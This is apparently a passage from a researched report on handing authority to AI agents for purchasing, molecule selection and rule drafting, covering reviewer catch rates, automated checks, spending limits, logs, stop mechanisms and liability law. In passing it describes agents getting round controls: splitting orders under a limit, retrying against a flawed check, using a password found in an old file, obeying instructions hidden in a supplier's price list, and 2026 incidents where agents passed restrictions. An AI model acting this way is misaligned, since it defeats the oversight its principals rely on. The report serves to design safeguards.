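|---|---|---|---|---|---|
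| 20 | 60% | $300 | $30 | 12 | 8 |
| 40 | 25% | $125 | $15 | 10 | 30 |
| 120 | 5% | $25 | $5 | 6 | 114 |

Review is worthwhile in every row, so a manager who relied on the formula alone would keep adding contracts. But the reviewer catches half as many errors a day when she reads 120 contracts as when she reads 20, because each extra contract takes attention away from the others. The firm should therefore compare the total number of errors caught at different workloads. If it has 120 contracts a day and only one reviewer, she would catch more errors by reading 20 of them carefully.

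An average loss can mislead even more. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $1,000 each and the hundredth costs $4.9 million. The average is still about $50,000. If the reviewer catches 60% of the small errors but never the large one, because it sits in a clause she doesn't understand, a review saves about $6 instead of the $300 implied by the average loss. The catch rate for expensive errors matters most, and errors that are hard to see tend to become expensive.

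The firm may not find this out from its own records. At these rates, a large error occurs once in 10,000 contracts, so a firm that has signed 2,000 has an 82% chance of never having seen one. The typical loss in its records would be $1,000, so it could easily decide that a $30 review was a waste of money.

Some decisions have no sensible figure for *L*. A firm that goes bankrupt can't make up the loss on later contracts, and no saving elsewhere compensates a volunteer who dies in a trial. In these cases the principal should first decide what chance of such an outcome it can accept, then check whether review brings the risk below that level. If it doesn't, the agent needs tighter limits, or the decision should stay with people.

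### How much one person can read

Reviewers can quickly have too much to read. In the UK's consultation on water, experts spent 22 hours on 50,000 responses, or about 1.6 seconds on each. If the average response was 200 words long, a person would need about 50 seconds to read one and nearly 700 hours to read them all. In 22 hours, one person could read about 1,600. A random sample of that size is enough to estimate the share of people who raised a theme to within about 2.5 percentage points, but it would probably miss a single important letter like the railway engineer's.

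The same calculation applies to purchasing. If an agent closes 2,000 negotiations and a manager spends 15 minutes on each contract, the review takes 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work. A chemist with a shortlist of 30 molecules has far less to check, and laboratory tests will catch some of the errors she misses. Reviewers are under the most pressure when agents produce a lot of text and no later test exists to catch errors. According to the Ford School (2025), Ben Green told the Financial Times that the people overseeing government algorithms also have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

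### Sampling, planted errors and second reviewers

Since nobody can read everything properly, a firm could review a random sample. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 contracts and would have caught any, the firm can be about 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 1%. If she catches only 60% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.7%. Sampling helps the firm estimate how often the agent makes errors but doesn't correct those in unread contracts, so it suits decisions that the firm can reverse. There seems to be no trial comparing sampled review of an agent's work with full review.

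A more common proposal is to let low-risk actions through and ask a person about the rest. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends this, along with a list of actions that are never allowed. Yan's experiment suggests that fewer requests don't automatically lead to more careful answers. One group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about, compared with 40% among people who had approved everything one by one. The first group may have felt that their rules already protected them. (Yan added some people to that group later without random assignment, so the difference is less certain than it looks.)

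People may be better at reviewing plans than single steps. Anthropic's customers reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission. Many of those rejections must reflect taste or a change of mind, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors people catch. Still, a purchasing manager who sees a plan to offer exclusivity can object before the supplier hears the offer.

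A firm can estimate *d* by planting errors. It might put 50 contracts with a known bad clause among the real ones and count how many the reviewer rejects. If she rejects 30, her catch rate for that kind of error is probably between 46% and 74%. Anthropic's experiment worked this way, which shows that planted errors can measure review. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting errors to keep reviewers alert, along with rotating staff and separating the roles of user and overseer, but they did not test any of these ideas. The firm must also ensure that no planted clause reaches a supplier.

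As with agents that check each other, a second human reviewer helps less if both reviewers miss the same errors. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) makes the same point formally for a person and an AI, whose shared blind spots limit what they gain by working together. A firm can make it less likely that both reviewers miss the same error by choosing people with different training, such as a lawyer and an engineer, and by hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second. How much these steps help in reviewing agents' work is untested.

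### AI reviewers

AI reviewers have the best published catch rates. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and it did no worse as sessions got longer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which agents had overstepped their instructions. The company says the check can't replace careful human review when the stakes are high. A command that deletes a database is also easier to recognise than a contract clause that looks ordinary but gives away too much.

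An AI reviewer may share the agent's errors, especially if both run on the same model, and it has biases of its own. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening changed an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Making the judge disregard such claims also lost some helpful corrections. So the claim "legal has approved all terms" in an agent's summary could influence an AI reviewer much as it would a tired manager.

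Using AI to direct a person's attention may work better than using it to replace the person. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also a preprint, reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. They could consult ChatGPT recommendations, which were wrong in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of other families. Their scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy figure, but it is one of the few tests of a remedy with a recent model and planted errors.

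People may approve an overreaching action even when it is flagged for review. In another group in Yan's experiment, an AI model selected which actions needed approval. It flagged all seven overreaching ones, but participants still approved 46% of them. The screen didn't show why approval was needed, which may partly explain the result.

### Making reviewers slow down

A company could also impose a delay before anyone can click "approve". Nobody seems to have tested this for agents, and *Stuck on Suggestions* gives some reason to doubt that time alone is enough. In that study, experts gave in to wrong advice roughly 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although their estimates were further from the truth when they gave in under pressure.

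How people use the time probably matters more. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which asking people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation made them rely on it less. A manager could write down the worst terms she would accept before opening the agent's contract, and an official could list the alternatives worth considering before reading the draft rule. This takes longer and will annoy people, so it makes sense only for important decisions.

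Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. *Trusting the Tool* could reconcile these findings, because it reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. For example, a link to the paragraph of the crash report that supports a speed limit would make the limit easy to check, but a page of fluent reasoning would not.

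### What imperfect review can still do

Defenders of human review can reply that it doesn't have to catch most errors to be useful, because the chance of getting caught changes how people behave. For example, a supplier might gain $10,000 from a hidden renewal clause if the buyer missed it, but lose $30,000 of business if the buyer noticed. At a catch rate of 25%, the supplier's expected gain and loss are both $7,500, so any higher rate makes the trick unprofitable. At 13.6%, the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, it would still be profitable.

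Deterrence works on suppliers, and on managers who might otherwise give an agent a vague order to "maximise savings" without asking how, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The agent has no job or reputation to lose, and review changes its behaviour only if developers use the results in training. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals could enter training and reinforce poor oversight. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

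Review also establishes who is responsible. When a named official has signed a rule, citizens and judges know whom to question, even if she missed an error. But holding her responsible is fair only if she had a real chance of finding it. A reviewer who is given 120 contracts in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, and the manager who set that workload bears much of the blame for what she misses. A record of how many decisions a reviewer was assigned and how long she spent on each would help show whether she or her manager should answer for a mistake.

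## What should be in place before authority is handed over

Because human reviewers miss so many errors, a principal needs safeguards that still work when nobody notices a problem. It also has to decide how much authority to hand over. Some experts want to rule out fully autonomous agents, while others want AI to advise and people to decide. Many companies hand over authority in stages.

### Never building fully autonomous agents

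*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent narrowly, as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance. A less autonomous agent may choose which step to take, how to take it and when to stop, but it can only use functions that a developer gave it.

A developer who controls which functions an agent can use can leave out any that send messages to outsiders, but an agent that writes its own functions might create one. Actions that are safe on their own can also combine to cause harm, which is harder to foresee when the agent invents some of the actions. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit to weigh against these risks. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing different warning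 systems.

The paper sorts possible benefits and harms described in research, product marketing and news reports, but doesn't measure how often the harms occur. The break-ins of 2026 have since given the paper some support, because agents got past restrictions their developers expected to hold.

However, an agent could do much of the possible harm in purchasing, drug design and rule-making without writing new code. With an e-mail account and a contract template, it could sign 2,000 bad contracts unsupervised and still not be fully autonomous under this definition. Human control also helps only if people can use it in time. In the flash crash of 2010, an automatic pause halted the fall in prices within minutes, probably before anyone understood the cause. A ban on full autonomy therefore works better as an outer limit than as a guide to what a principal may delegate.

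### Keeping AI as an adviser

The economist Daron Acemoglu argues in Gulf Times that AI agents should give people tailored recommendations and leave the decisions to them. He says that people learn and find purpose by making decisions, and that autonomous agents would replace more workers than agents that only advise. He also expects autonomous agents to damage bargaining. Few people have the nerve to refuse every compromise, but a company could train an agent to do so. If everyone had such agents, negotiations would resemble the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve.

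The packing-box example illustrates the cost. Suppose two flexible agents split the $20 surplus equally, a tough agent gets $15 of it from a flexible one, and two tough agents reach no deal. Each strategy earns more when most other agents use the opposite one, and the two earn the same when half of all agents are tough. A quarter of negotiations then fail, and each side averages $7.50 instead of $10. The evidence for this is mixed. Ruthless agents in the MIT competition lost many deals, but they also struggled to earn much, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

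The main drawback of keeping AI as an adviser is that it rules out delegation where delegation is most useful. An adviser would have helped little with Walmart's small contracts, for example, because a buyer would still have had to read its advice. People may also accept the advice so routinely that the AI in effect decides, as ChatGPT did with the cancelled grants. Acemoglu's position is most convincing for decisions that someone must be able to justify personally, such as a new regulation.

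### Delegating by degrees

The third approach gives an agent a small amount of authority and extends it if the agent does well. Duet describes an authorisation record in which the same agent can have different permissions for different tasks, and a company can withdraw them if problems appear. The record treats agents that work together as one system, so a company can't overlook what they could do by combining their permissions.

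Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, said in October 2026 that no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator, according to 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. At first the agent proposes each move and a person approves it. Customers later let it handle deals of $10,000 on its own, then $20,000 and $100,000. Engineers stay involved in strategic contracts, which can be worth hundreds of millions. Keil is describing his own company's product, and he gives no error rates.

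Keil also argues that a company risks almost nothing by using an imperfect agent for purchases under $50,000, because nobody negotiated them before. That may be true of the price, but an agent that can accept a five-year exclusivity clause could leave the company worse off than if it had paid the invoice without negotiating.

Delegating authority gradually depends on good limits, tests and records. Even then, success at one level can be weak evidence about the next. For example, a supplier has more reason to manipulate a $100,000 negotiation than a $10,000 one. Competition also pushes companies to extend authority faster than their evidence justifies.

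### Limits enforced outside the model

Suppose a retailer gives its purchasing agent a monthly budget of $100,000 and a limit of $20,000 per contract. The agent cannot directly use the company's bank account or sign on its behalf. It sends each proposed order to a separate program, which checks the amount, the supplier and the type of purchase against what the retailer has authorized. The program refuses anything outside those limits, even if a supplier has persuaded the agent to propose the order.

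A simple limit is easy to get around, even by accident. The agent could split a $57,000 purchase into three orders of $19,000, so the program should also add up orders by supplier and by month. It has to count open offers too. If the agent sends ten $20,000 offers and every supplier accepts, the retailer owes $200,000, although the agent hadn't spent any of its budget when it made the offers.

Limiting an agent's tools also limits the harm it can do. An agent that can read only the product catalogue can't leak employees' salaries. But these limits fail if the agent finds another way to get the data, such as a password in an old file, and they don't stop it from lying in the e-mails it has to send.

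### Automatic checks

A second program can check whether an action makes sense, as well as whether the agent has permission for it. In purchasing, it could calculate the expected profit and reject any contract that would lose money. Even leading models accepted such contracts in about 0.2% of Liang and Xu's mixed pairings. The program could also compare the contract with the company's standard text and send any changed clause to a lawyer. In drug design, it could reject molecules with chemical groups that often damage DNA. In rule-making, it could confirm that every cited study exists and that every cross-reference leads to the right section.

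A check on whether a contract will be profitable is only as reliable as the numbers it uses. If the agent supplies the sales forecast, an inflated figure can make a losing contract look profitable, so the forecast should come from another source.

An agent can also get a bad result past a check by trying repeatedly. Suppose a check wrongly passes 2% of bad molecules, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that submits 50 bad molecules has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.98^50). The company should therefore limit the number of attempts. It should also tell the reviewer how many the agent made, because a molecule that passed after 49 others failed deserves less confidence than one that passed on the first attempt.

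### Tests in the setting where the agent will work

A company can test an agent with a shadow run, in which the agent receives real cases and proposes actions but nobody carries them out. Staff then compare its proposals with what people did. This helps the company learn more about how the agent will behave with its own suppliers, files and instructions, which benchmark scores don't show. An agency that wants an agent to draft rules could give it the material behind an old regulation and check whether it spots the problems that later came up in court. This test works only if the model didn't learn about those problems in training.

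Shadow runs leave a serious gap in testing negotiation agents, because nobody knows how a supplier would have answered an offer the agent never sent. A company can fill part of this gap by having staff play difficult suppliers who try to mislead the agent, then running a small pilot with real suppliers. The tests also need containment, since several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests.

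The results apply only to the version the company tested. A new model, a longer prompt or one additional tool can change the agent's behaviour, so the company should repeat at least a shorter version of the tests after each such change. The pass mark also matters, because 70 to 80% accuracy may sound good but can leave staff rechecking everything, as Seema Amble, a partner at the investment firm a16z, points out in the report by 鲍.

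### How long a record justifies more authority

A principal can estimate how much experience it needs before it removes a gate. Suppose a serious error would cost *L*, and the company will accept an average loss of *B* per contract. The error rate then has to be at most *B*/*L*. If the agent completes *n* contracts without a serious error, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, so it needs roughly

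*n* = 3*L* / *B*

A company that accepts an average loss of $50 needs 1,200 contracts if the possible loss is $20,000. If the possible loss rises to $200,000 and the acceptable average stays the same, it needs 12,000. At 100 such contracts a year, the company would take 12 years to reach 1,200 and 120 years to reach 12,000.

The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed any error and that future contracts will resemble past ones. Many companies will therefore never have a long enough record for large deals. They can instead reduce *L*, for example by negotiating a cap on their losses or a right to cancel. They can also add evidence from realistic tests, though simulated suppliers are a poor substitute for real ones with money at stake.

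Organizations should be ready to reduce an agent's authority as well as extend it. A company could decide in advance that if an agent invents even one quote, a human must approve every negotiation until someone finds the cause. Without such a rule, managers who have got used to the savings will be tempted to treat each failure as an exception.

### Logs and agent identity

If an agent uses an employee's account, nobody can later tell which of them placed an order. Each agent should have its own account, linked to a named person who answers for it and to the current version of its mandate. An agent could also carry a digital certificate that lets a supplier confirm that it acts for the retailer and may agree to contracts up to $20,000. This would protect the supplier against impostors and warn it when an offer exceeds the agent's authority. (It shouldn't reveal the highest price the retailer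 would pay for a particular item.)

The log should record the model version and prompt, what the agent read, which tools it used, what the checks blocked and who approved what. The agent shouldn't be able to edit it. Such a log can show that a price came from a supplier's third message, but not reliably why the model accepted it, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. Logs also contain trade secrets, and they prevent nothing if nobody reads them. Developers who supervise coding agents commonly leave them unread.

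### Time to undo a decision and a way to stop

A delay between a decision and its effects gives people a chance to catch errors that got past every check. The retailer could negotiate a right to cancel within 48 hours, although suppliers may charge for it. A drug company could wait a week between choosing a molecule and giving it to animals. In the US, an agency generally has to publish a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. A delay doesn't help with errors that stay hidden until after it ends, or with actions that nobody can reverse, such as an agent revealing the retailer's price ceiling to a supplier.

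People also need a way to stop the agent without its cooperation. A proper stop would cancel the agent's access to e-mail and payments, withdraw its open offers, halt any other agents it started and hand the unfinished work to someone who knows what to do with it. Switching off the model isn't enough, because suppliers may still accept offers it has already sent.

Companies should run drills for stopping an agent. If an agent sends 200 offers an hour and staff take half an hour to stop it after noticing a problem, another 100 offers will go out. A laboratory also has to work out which experiments it can interrupt safely.

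### Who has to honour an agent's contract

A company generally has to honour what its AI agent agrees to. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Ohio's version provides that two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms or knew about them. If a company's own agent agrees to something absurd, the act leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake.

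The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for governments (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, article 7 attributes an agent's action to the person who used the agent to carry it out. An unexpected result alone does not change this. Under article 10, a company cannot use automation as an excuse for breaking the law.

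Article 8, which countries can leave out, makes a narrow exception. The other side can't rely on an agent's action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the retailer's agent agrees to pay $104 a pallet, above its ceiling of $100. The supplier has no reason to suspect an error, so the retailer has to pay. If the agent agrees to $1,040, the supplier should realise that something has gone wrong. The article might also protect a retailer whose agent obeyed instructions that the supplier hid in a price list, unless a court thought the retailer should have expected such an attack.

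The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It also doesn't settle who pays for the damage from a bad contract, or whether the retailer can recover its losses from the vendor that supplied the agent.

Companies can agree on some of this themselves. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms for this purpose, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them. Some versions let a company disown an "unexpected outcome" if it promptly notifies the other side. One definition covers any action that departs from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract. A retailer might then try to cancel the $104 deal by pointing to a ceiling the supplier never saw. A careful supplier would therefore insist that the contract state the limits.

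*Quoine v B2C2* shows how judges have handled a simpler system. A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore cut it off from outside market prices. The trading company B2C2 had programmed its software with a fallback price, and the software sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, but in 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer had known and believed, because the software always produced the same output from the same input. That approach is hard to apply to a language model, whose offers nobody wrote or could have predicted exactly.

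In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline denied responsibility for the chatbot's answer, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned false information rather than a contract that an agent had negotiated, but it suggests that companies will struggle to avoid liability by blaming their software.

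### What drug regulators require of AI evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company would first define the question and the AI model's role in answering it. It would then assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Finally, it would plan and run tests of the model, document the results and decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

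One of the FDA's examples is a model that predicts which trial participants can safely go home without overnight monitoring. If the model alone decides and a wrong answer could kill someone, the risk is high and the company needs strong evidence. The company would need less evidence if a doctor also examined every participant.

The draft excludes drug discovery, so it doesn't cover an agent that proposes or ranks molecules. The European Medicines Agency's 2024 reflection paper covers discovery and rates the risk there as generally low, because a poor model mostly wastes the company's own money. It calls for more scrutiny if the results become part of the evidence for approval. In January 2026, the two agencies published ten shared principles, which include defining a model's role clearly and monitoring it over time.

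None of these documents is binding, and none determines who pays if a bad prediction harms a volunteer. The company that sponsors the trial remains responsible to regulators, and injured volunteers would normally have to rely on its insurance or general liability law for compensation. Nobody is held responsible if the agent ranks a useful molecule too low for anyone to test it.

### Who answers for an AI-drafted rule

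A US court can set aside a badly reasoned rule, whether a person or an AI drafted it, but it will rarely award compensation, because federal law generally protects the government from claims over policy choices. A company that spent $5 million complying with such a rule would probably not get the money back, and a family harmed because the rule was too weak would probably not be compensated either.

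No general law requires an agency to disclose that AI drafted a particular rule, though the White House budget office requires agencies to list their AI uses each year. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency's list for 2025 had 82 entries, some of them not public. The agency classed two uses as high-impact, one already in operation and one planned. Such a list may show that an agency has a drafting tool, but not which paragraphs of a rule the tool wrote.

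Courts have long expected agencies to publish the important studies and data behind a proposal. This expectation arguably covers a cost estimate that an AI model produced, but probably not the model's choice of words or the options it left out. An agency could close part of this gap by stating in each proposal what AI did and keeping the prompts until the deadline for lawsuits has passed.

### Human oversight in the EU and Singapore

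Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

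These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Most of the agents discussed here would fall outside Article 14 even then. Ordinary purchasing and drafting regulations are not on the high-risk list, and the Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research. Software that drafts safety rules for gas pipes does not count as high-risk, although software that helps control the gas supply may. Article 14 would cover a shop manager like Luna when it selects staff, but not when it orders stock. Where the article does apply, it can't ensure that the overseer notices errors.

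Singapore's framework is broader but voluntary. The government launched it in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, advises organisations to assess risks before deployment by considering what the agent can do, how autonomous it is and whether its actions are reversible. They may then limit the agent's scope.

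Singapore's framework applies to agents that an organisation buys as well as those it builds. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. But the framework itself sets no penalty for ignoring it and creates no right to compensation. Computer Weekly reports that IMDA is still developing guidelines for testing agents, so companies have to decide for themselves what testing is sufficient.

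### Three decisions and the authority they could support

These conditions lead to different arrangements for different decisions. The table applies them to a $20,000 software renewal, the choice of a molecule for animal tests and a draft rule on pipeline safety. The pipeline case is realistic. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026) reports that the US Transportation Department, which writes the rules meant to stop gas pipelines from exploding, plans to draft rules with Gemini.

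| | $20,000 software renewal | Molecule for animal tests | Draft pipeline-safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Negotiate and sign a one-year renewal on the company's standard terms | Rank candidates, order routine laboratory tests and set out the case for and against each | Search earlier rules and accident reports, draft text from an official's decisions and check references |
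| Gate | Separate software checks the price, length and clauses, and a person approves any change to the standard terms | Laboratory results confirm the predictions, then a chemist and a toxicologist choose | An official records the main choices and reasons before the agent drafts, then engineers and lawyers check the text before public comment |
| Who answers | The buyer has to honour the contract and may have a claim against the agent's vendor | The drug company answers for the choice, and a named study director for how the laboratory runs the study | The agency has to defend the rule in court but will rarely owe compensation |
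| What would justify more autonomy | About 1,200 renewals without a serious error, or a right to cancel that limits the loss | Better choices than chemists made, over many projects with known results | Accurate drafts of minor technical corrections, with officials still deciding on safety limits |

The software renewal is the task that can be delegated most fully. Its price is easy to check, the standard terms limit what the agent can give away, and a bad contract ends after a year. The figure of 1,200 applies only if a serious error costs no more than $20,000. If the software stores customers' medical records, a weak security clause could cost far more, and a person should read the contract whatever its price.

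A track record for choosing molecules will take much longer to build. Suppose 40% of the molecules chemists choose fail animal tests for toxicity, compared with 30% of those an agent chooses. A trial would need about 350 molecules from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies test that many, but several could pool unpublished results from old projects and ask the agent to choose among the same candidates. Until the agent has a track record, the chemist and toxicologist should keep the decision, especially since the agent's ranking of candidates already saves them most of the searching.

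In the pipeline case, suppose the rule sets how quickly an operator must shut off the gas after a pipe bursts. A shorter deadline could save lives but require expensive automatic valves. An agent can collect the accident data, estimate the costs and draft both versions of the rule. However accurate the drafts are, an official still has to decide how much the public should pay for a lower risk of an explosion, and be able to defend that choice. US pipeline law adds a useful check by having a committee of government, industry and public members review proposed safety standards. The department has to publish its reasons if it rejects the committee's conclusions.
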